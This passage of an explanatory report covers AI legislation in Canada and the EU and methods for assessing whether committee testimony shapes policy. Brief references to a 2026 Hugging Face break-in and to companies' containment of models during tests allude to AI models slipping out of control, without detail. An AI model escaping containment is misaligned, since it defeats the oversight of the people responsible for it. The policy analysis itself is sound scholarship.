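Canada's government drafted its AI legislation before consulting on it. In June 2022 the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced Bill C-27, which combined a new privacy law with an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The AI part would have regulated "high-impact" systems but left the government to define them later, so witnesses had to comment without knowing which systems it would cover.

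The House of Commons industry committee began hearing evidence in September 2023. That month civil society groups and academics complained in an open letter that the government hadn't consulted the public before writing the AI part. Officials pointed to more than 300 meetings since the bill's introduction. Critics replied that most had been with businesses, and that meetings after a bill is written can only change its details. Several critics wanted Parliament to remove the AI part and start again.

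Champagne told the committee at the start of its hearings that he would amend the bill, but MPs didn't receive the full text of his AI amendments until late November. By then, witnesses had spent two months discussing a version the minister no longer wanted. His amendments listed classes of high-impact systems, including those used in hiring, healthcare and policing, and gave the proposed AI commissioner a stronger role. They also added duties for general-purpose models. The first two changes addressed complaints that critics had made for more than a year. The duties for general-purpose models may have been more a response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released five months after Champagne introduced the bill.

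Bengio testified in February 2024 that AI with superhuman abilities might arrive within two decades or even a few years, and he urged MPs to pass the law quickly even if it was imperfect. He wanted developers of the most powerful systems to register them with the government immediately. He and the bill's critics disagreed mostly about which mistake would be harder to fix. Bengio was more afraid of having no law when dangerous systems appeared, while the critics feared that a badly designed law would become permanent and that the people it affected would have had no part in writing it.

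Neither got what they wanted. The committee began reviewing the bill clause by clause in spring 2024, but got stuck on the privacy provisions and never reached the AI part. Bill C-27 died on 6 January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session. The critics' advice to separate the two laws looks better in hindsight, although a separate AI bill could also have stalled in a divided Parliament.

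Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said he wouldn't bring the old AI act back in the same form. That autumn, with no bill in front of it, the Commons ethics committee began studying the challenges AI poses and how to regulate it.

### How general-purpose models entered the EU's AI Act

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models. It regulated particular uses of AI, such as software for hiring. National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the European Union, began adding provisions on general-purpose AI in late 2021. The release of ChatGPT a year later made the gap in the proposal much harder to ignore.

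The European Parliament had two lead negotiators on the act, Brando Benifei of Italy and Dragoș Tudorache of Romania. They worked out compromises in private with members from the other political groups, and committees then voted on the result. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission also negotiated the final text in private. A public hearing is a poor way to influence such talks, because it usually happens before the disputed wording exists.

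Open letters worked better, at least as a source of pressure. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published the letter, signed by Bengio, that called for a pause in AI training. The following month a dozen members of the Parliament, including Benifei and Tudorache, responded with their own letter. They thought parts of the institute's letter were too alarmist but shared the institute's concern about the speed of progress. They promised rules designed for these models but did not take up the call for a pause. The rules did not originate with the institute's letter, since the two lead negotiators had started circulating draft obligations before it appeared.

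Companies pushed back against the EU's proposed rules. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, *Time* magazine revealed in June 2023. That month the European Parliament voted for duties on developers of general-purpose models, and more than 150 executives signed a letter warning that the Parliament's version of the law would damage European competitiveness.

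The strongest challenge to the draft EU AI Act's binding rules for foundation models came from France, Germany and Italy, which proposed in November 2023 to replace them with codes of conduct. Two European developers, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, had lobbied against strict rules, and Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Companies with a government's support have an advantage over witnesses before a parliamentary committee, because governments vote on the law.

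The negotiators agreed in December 2023 on two sets of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

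The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to models that the threshold misses. Bommasani and colleagues recommended this flexibility to California, and the Assembly committee's analysis quoted the passage at length. SB 53 adopted a weaker version, in which a state department can only suggest new definitions to the legislature.

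It is hard to tell which meeting produced which European clause. The Parliament's lead negotiators must publish their meetings with lobbyists, but the entries list the organisation and the subject, not what anyone asked for. In California, a researcher can trace CalChamber's complaint about shutdowns from a letter to an amended sentence, but there is no similar public record of the private European talks of December 2023.

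The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models a year later. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which gave outside experts more power than testimony had given them anywhere else. Independent academics and specialists wrote the code after taking comments from nearly 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Bengio, who had testified to American senators and Canadian MPs without getting the laws he asked for, helped draft the code's safety chapter as chair of one of the groups responsible for it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must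 still show some other way that it is obeying the act.

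## How much influence can be credited to testimony

Yoshua Bengio's influence on the EU's code of practice is easy to establish, because he chaired a group that wrote part of it. The influence of a witness who only testifies is much harder to establish, because the public record usually shows just that the witness asked for something and that legislators later did something similar.

When a bill contains a witness's proposal, the strength of this evidence for the witness's influence depends on how likely the proposal was to appear anyway. In a hypothetical case, a senator's bill has a 90% chance of containing the proposal if the witness persuades the senator, and a 60% chance if the witness has no effect, because the idea is popular. If the two explanations seem equally likely at first, finding the proposal in the bill raises the probability of influence from 50% to only 60%, which is 0.9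 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6).

A match between testimony and a bill is much stronger evidence of influence when the shared language is unusual. For example, a bill might repeat an odd definition that only one witness had used. If that would happen 30% of the time with influence and 1% of the time without it, the match would raise the probability of influence from 50% to about 97%.

Most matches between testimony and AI policy involve popular ideas rather than unusual definitions, so they are weak evidence that the testimony shaped the policy. Audits, incident reports, licences and whistleblower protection are standard tools in medicine, aviation and finance, and many people had recommended each of them for AI before any particular hearing.

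### Why testimony and policy match anyway

A committee chair can invite witnesses who already agree with him or her. Ban and colleagues note that the chair has the final say over invitations, and that committees use hearings on a bill partly to "build a case" for it. If every witness supports a bill and it then passes, the testimony matches the law, but the bill might have passed without the testimony.

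An organisation may also be invited to testify because it already has influence. Scott (2010), who studied networks of interest groups, treats an invitation both as a way to gain influence and as a sign of having it. If a company often testifies and often gets the policies it wants, both may be due to its size.

*UK parliamentary select committees*, by the LSE GV314 Group, provides some evidence that committees do not simply pick their allies as witnesses. The group surveyed 919 people who had given evidence to British committees, some of them to an earlier Lords inquiry into AI. Of those who gave an opinion on the committee's report, 62% agreed with its broad conclusions and 11% disagreed. Witnesses invited to speak were more likely to disagree than people who had only submitted written evidence, which is the opposite of what favouritism would produce. But the survey is weak evidence about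 American chairs with a bill to pass, because British select committees contain several parties and seldom have a bill to defend.

Major events also make the influence of testimony hard to isolate, because witnesses and legislators respond to them at the same time. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, researchers, senators and MPs all started asking how companies contain their models during tests. They would have started to sound alike even if they had never met. Committees also hold more hearings after a shock, so testimony tends to increase just before legislation does, whether or not it influences that legislation.

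An organisation that testifies for five minutes may also lobby by meeting members in private, sending their staff draft amendments and paying for advertising. When a company both lobbies and testifies, it is nearly impossible for outsiders to separate the two effects. OpenAI was meeting members of Congress before the "Rogue AI" hearing, which Sam Altman declined to attend. If the eventual law suits OpenAI, testimony by the company at that hearing can be ruled out as a cause.

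Governments also accept proposals that they were going to carry out anyway. This problem can create an impressive result out of nothing.

### An invented example

A government may accept a recommendation that echoes testimony because the recommendation was already its policy. Suppose a committee makes 20 recommendations, 12 of which echo something a witness said, and the government accepts six of those 12 and two of the other eight. The recommendations that echo witnesses are accepted at twice the rate of the others. But if four of the six were already government policy before the inquiry began, the higher rate is weak evidence that the testimony had influence.

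| Recommendations (invented figures) | Number | Accepted | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo a witness | 12 | 6 | 50 |
| Don't echo a witness | 8 | 2 | 25 |
| Echo a witness, leaving out the four that were already policy | 8 | 2 | 25 |

Once the researcher leaves out those four, the witnesses' rate is the same as everyone else's and the apparent effect disappears.

The researcher should also check the recommendations that didn't echo a witness. If one of the two accepted from that group was also existing policy, the group's acceptance rate falls to one in seven, or 14%, and the witnesses' recommendations again have the higher rate. With numbers this small, luck matters too. Even in the original figures, if the government had accepted eight of the 20 recommendations at random, there would have been about a one-in-four chance that at least six were among the 12 that echoed a witness.

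Manifestos, budgets and dated speeches help show what a government had already planned, but ministers often decide things privately and announce them later. A department may even save an announcement for its reply to the committee, since that makes both the department and the committee look good.

### Counting accepted recommendations

The best-known attempt to measure committee influence in Britain is Benton and Russell's study of seven Commons committees from 1997 to 2010. The government accepted 40% of the committees' recommendations. Geddes reports that the rate was 55% for recommendations calling for small changes, 31% for medium ones and 14% for large ones.

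The steep fall is to be expected if ministers mostly accept recommendations that require little of them. Dunleavy argues in *How effective are the Commons’ two committee systems at scrutinising government policy-making* that the small changes should hardly count. MPs and officials admit to writing "chaff", which means recommendations for minor things that ministers already want to do. Chaff makes a committee look cooperative and helps MPs from the governing party to sign a report that is critical elsewhere.

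Dunleavy therefore sets those changes aside and looks at what the government did. Of the roughly 1,330 recommendations that Benton and Russell could track, 20% were for medium or large changes that the government carried out, and 15% were for changes of that size that it clearly rejected. Only 2% were for large changes that ministers took up, or perhaps 25 or 30 in 13 years from seven committees. Dunleavy still considers this a creditable record.

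Excluding every small recommendation probably goes too far, because some small changes are new and useful. Requiring companies to report AI incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days changes little wording but could matter a great deal in an emergency. Researchers want to know whether the government would have acted without the testimony, and the size of a recommendation is only a rough proxy for that.

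Counts can also miss influence that never appears in a government reply. Benton and Russell found several kinds in their interviews. Committees contributed to public debate, drew ministers' attention to neglected subjects and helped to settle disputes between departments. They supplied expert evidence that others used later. They exposed bad decisions and made officials explain them. Officials also took more care over decisions because they feared having to defend them to a committee. The Institute for Government, which conducted more than forty interviews about three committees, urged committees to put more time into their "softer" sources of influence.

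Fear of being questioned by a committee could have a large effect on AI companies. A company might improve its containment in the weeks before its executives face MPs, and the change wouldn't appear in any committee recommendation. But outsiders would struggle to tell whether the hearing or the latest break-in had caused it. Because such an effect is easy to claim and hard to disprove, committees shouldn't get credit for it unless at least an interview or a document supports the claim.

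Dunleavy also describes a study in which counting successful amendments greatly understated the influence of ordinary MPs and peers. More than 99% of the amendments that British ministers propose to bills succeed, compared with fewer than 1% of everyone else's. Russell and Philip Cowley examined more than 4,360 amendments and found that nearly three-quarters of the government's own had little policy substance. They traced over 60% of the government amendments that did change policy, or 117 amendments, to parliamentarians outside the government. Typically, a member proposed a change and withdrew it when the minister promised to reconsider, and the minister later proposed something similar. A witness may have given the member the idea, but finding that out would mean tracing each amendment back another step.

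### What witnesses think they achieved

It is easier to ask witnesses how much influence they think they had. In the LSE survey, 40% of witnesses who had seen the committee's report thought their evidence had a moderate or large impact on it. Another 36% thought the impact was small, 14% could find no trace of their evidence, and 10% didn't know.

These answers puzzled the LSE GV314 Group, since a short report can hardly reflect so many people. The group checked a separate sample of 21 reports, from inquiries with 2,244 witnesses, and found that 56% of the witnesses weren't cited at all and only 14% were cited more than three times.

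The two samples contain different people, and the survey reached very few private individuals, who rarely think they had much impact. Citations can also overstate or understate a witness's influence. A committee may cite one witness for a point that ten others made, or mention a witness politely and ignore the argument. Still, a witness who finds a familiar recommendation in a report is naturally tempted to take credit for it, and cannot know how many others wrote the same thing.

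Of the people who gave only written evidence, 22% said they had a moderate or large impact, compared with 48% of those who gave only oral evidence and 62% of those who gave both. Speaking to MPs may increase a witness's influence, or committees may invite people whose written evidence has already impressed them.

More surprisingly, people from think tanks were the most likely to think their evidence had made much difference (68%), while only 29% of people from private companies thought so. This counts against the fear that companies dominate committee reports, but it doesn't show that companies lack power, because a firm with direct access to ministers may not much care what a select committee writes.

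### Does advocacy change policy at all?

American researchers have usually tried to relate advocacy to what Congress enacts, which is a harder test than whether a report mentions a witness. But scholars tend to study famous fights, where lobbying was intense and something happened. Burstein, in *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress*, avoided this problem by randomly sampling policy proposals, most of which the public never heard about, and looking for a link between each proposal's fate and the advocacy reported in newspapers and other publications.

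In his 2014 book, Burstein found that publicly visible advocacy had virtually no impact on policy change, but he didn't think this settled the matter for testimony. The next chapter, "Advocacy, Information, and Policy Innovation," points out that legislators ask for the information they get at hearings, so testimony might work better than a protest or an advertisement.

In 2007, Paul Burstein and Elizabeth Hirsh coded what witnesses said at hearings on a random sample of policy proposals to test whether testimony affects which proposals pass. They found some support for an effect, particularly for information about whether a policy would work. But supporters of a sound policy have more good evidence to offer, and a sound policy may also pass more easily for other reasons. A link between supportive evidence and passage therefore doesn't prove that the testimony changed any votes.

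*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) follows a random sample of nearly 100 issues and draws on more than 300 interviews with the people involved. On most of the issues, policy hadn't changed four years later. The side with more money had only a slight advantage, partly because rich organisations were often on both sides.

Since most proposals in Congress fail, a witness who opposes a new law will usually appear to have won. Congress had enacted no licensing scheme for AI models by December 2026. Testimony against licensing may have contributed to that, but the result would very likely have been the same without it. An opponent deserves more credit for an unusual outcome, such as the removal of a clause from a bill that was otherwise moving ahead.

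*Why Do Lobbying, Protest, and Other Forms of Advocacy Often Fail* (Burstein, 2020) considers why researchers so often fail to find the effects they expect from advocacy. The reasons it considers include the bias towards existing policy, the choice of issues, the way researchers measure advocacy, and public opinion. If voters already want something, an advocate who asks for it may have little additional influence.

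Kevin Esterling's work suggests when expertise might matter more. *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2004), from which Ban and colleagues took the idea of analytical information, argues that interest groups can help Congress use research well. Lobbyists don't want to waste effort on a policy that will fail, so they have a reason to study the evidence, and legislators can learn from the lobbyists' arguments how settled that evidence is. One of Esterling's cases was the market in pollution permits that Congress created in 1990 to reduce acid rain. Economists had worked out in advance how such a market could lower the cost of cutting pollution, so legislators had a specific prediction to examine.

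On this account, expert testimony should have the most effect where researchers can predict what a policy would do. For example, Chris Painter could tell California's legislators roughly what safety tests cost and how long they take. Researchers cannot predict in the same way whether licensing would prevent a catastrophe, because there is no record of licensed and unlicensed AI industries to compare. Legislators who hear confident testimony on both sides of that question have little choice but to rely on trust, party or instinct.

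Reviews of the wider research are more optimistic about influence than Burstein. In *Informational Lobbying*, Lerner (2020) was 85% confident that giving legislators information can shift policy from what it would otherwise have been. This requires only that lobbying works sometimes, and later experiments cast doubt on whether it usually does. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2024) reported four field experiments in two American state legislatures, in which lobbyists approached randomly chosen legislators. They found no effect. Randomization removes most of the problems that affect studies of testimony, so these results deserve a lot of weight, although a lobbyist's private approach differs from a televised public hearing.

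### Studies of technology companies

Research on AI policy has concentrated on the power of companies. In an influential account in *Policy and Society*, Shaleen Khanal, Hongzhou Zhang and Araz Taeihagh start from a standard theory in which policy changes when a recognised problem, an available solution and favourable politics come together. They argue that large technology companies are now active in all three areas. A company can release a product like ChatGPT that creates a new problem, offer its own solution, and lobby the politicians who have to choose a remedy. Khanal and colleagues add technology to the theory as a separate factor because the companies control how it develops.

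Their theory explains why a company executive makes an unusual witness. A professor who testifies about a coming model is predicting what somebody else will do, while the executive may have already decided it. The article shows how companies could get their way but doesn't measure how often they do. A fair test would include cases where companies lost, such as the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a ban on state AI laws that much of the industry had wanted.

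In 2024, Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture in AI. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which subjects policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the control of information. The experts worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favour some goals too heavily.

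Interviews can reveal methods that hearing transcripts don't record, but they can't establish how common those methods are. Fifteen of the 17 experts could have mentioned agenda-setting because it is widespread or because they had read the same articles. The 2026 catalogue of corporate capture has a similar limit because it draws on news stories. Still, the prominence of agenda-setting suggests that comparing testimony with laws can miss some influence. If a company persuades senators to spend a hearing on competition with China so that they don't ask about liability, for example, its success won't appear as text shared by its testimony and a law.

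### Process tracing

Researchers can use process tracing to explain a single decision. They list the steps that must have happened if the testimony mattered, do the same for the best rival explanation, and look for evidence that fits only one explanation. Some evidence can rule an explanation out. For example, testimony in May 2025 can't have prompted a ban on state AI laws that was already in the House budget bill. Other evidence is strong because it would be very unlikely if the rival explanation were true, such as an email showing that a staff member pasted a witness's paragraph into a draft.

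A letter from CalChamber may have led an Assembly committee to limit the shutdown clause in California's SB 1047 to copies of a model within the developer's control. For that to be true, staff must have read the letter before settling on the change, and the change must have addressed the letter's complaint. The public record is consistent with this, because the staff's analysis discusses the letter and contains the narrower clause. The spoken testimony came too late to have caused the change. The rival explanation is that developers of open models were making the same complaint in public, and that Wiener would have given way even without the letter. Both explanations predict the same amendment, so the amendment isn't evidence for one over the other. A staff email crediting the letter would support CalChamber's influence, while a draft of the amendment that predates the letter would rule it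 out. Without either, CalChamber is best seen as one likely contributor among several.

For most AI cases, the documents that could settle whether testimony influenced policy are private. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and its committees generally keep unpublished records closed for at least 20 years in the Senate and 30 in the House. Researchers can fill some of the gap by interviewing staff, members and witnesses separately about where an idea came from, before memories fade.

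*Evidence use by parliamentary committees*, an article by Geddes published by PSA Parliaments, says that in Britain officials rely mainly on written evidence and MPs on oral evidence, so a researcher tracing the influence of testimony would need to check both. Geddes also proposes that committees publish summaries of focus groups, surveys and other informal evidence to give it proper status. These summaries would also show researchers what else members had heard.

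### Text matching

Text matching can cover thousands of documents, while process tracing covers one decision at a time. A program splits testimony and bills into short passages, removes standard legal phrases and scores how closely the wording of each pair matches. Researchers then read the closest pairs and check which text came first.

Comparing a bill's text with its possible sources works best when legislators copy. In 2019 *USA Today*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity compared state bills with model bills written by interest groups. They found more than 10,000 bills in eight years that were almost entirely copies, and more than 2,100 of them became law. The interest groups clearly supplied the wording in those cases, but the legislators who introduced the bills may already have wanted such laws.

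Testimony is harder to match to bills, because witnesses talk about aims and bills are written in legal language. A program that matches words would count "supply chains" and "safety brakes" as ideas taken from the July 2023 hearing, although senators had changed what both phrases meant. Newer language models can match paraphrased ideas, but they will also find many more matches that exist only because the idea was common.

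Human judgement can reduce these errors. *Policy Influence*, a study of rulemaking by American government agencies, used computational methods to identify which organisations were lobbying together. A person then coded, for a random sample of rules, whether each coalition had got what it wanted. Coalitions had more success when they mobilised public pressure. Agency rules suit this method because an agency usually publishes a draft, collects comments and then publishes a final version, so researchers can see what changed.

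A similar study of AI laws would need dated drafts, every submission, and a record of which requests failed. The failures matter because an organisation that makes 100 requests will match something by chance. The study would also need a comparison group, perhaps submissions that arrived after the committee had settled its text. Those can't have influenced the text, so the rate at which they match the final law estimates how much agreement comes from ideas everybody shared. California publishes enough drafts and letters to begin such a study. The private talks that produced the final text of the EU's AI Act would be much harder to study.

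### Natural experiments

Neither method can show for certain what would have happened without the testimony. A natural experiment comes closer because it uses an event that changes what legislators hear for reasons unrelated to the policy. The nearest example so far is the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment, which changed the choice of witnesses at two House committees far more than at others. But no one has yet tested whether that change in witnesses affected laws.

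Researchers could look for AI hearings that a snowstorm or a government shutdown cancelled, and compare what happened to their topics with what happened to topics whose hearings went ahead. They could also compare committee members who heard a witness with members who missed the session because of a conflicting vote. If the members who attended were more likely to raise the witness's argument later or to co-sponsor a related bill, the testimony would be a plausible reason. The comparison would have to exclude members who skipped the hearing from lack of interest, since they would probably have ignored the argument anyway.

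Committees could produce better evidence of influence by choosing some witnesses by lottery. The inquiries that the LSE group examined received written evidence from an average of 85 people and oral evidence from 22. When staff can't choose between several equally good candidates for the last seat on a panel, they could draw lots. Over many inquiries, researchers could then compare how often the arguments of the candidates who were and weren't chosen reached the final report. Committees would give up very little, because they would use the lottery only for near ties, and it might bring in some witnesses they don't already know. The results would measure only influence on reports, and only for borderline candidates. Sam Altman was not a borderline candidate, so researchers assessing the influence of his 2023 testimony on licensing will have to rely on process tracing and whatever documents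 eventually become public.
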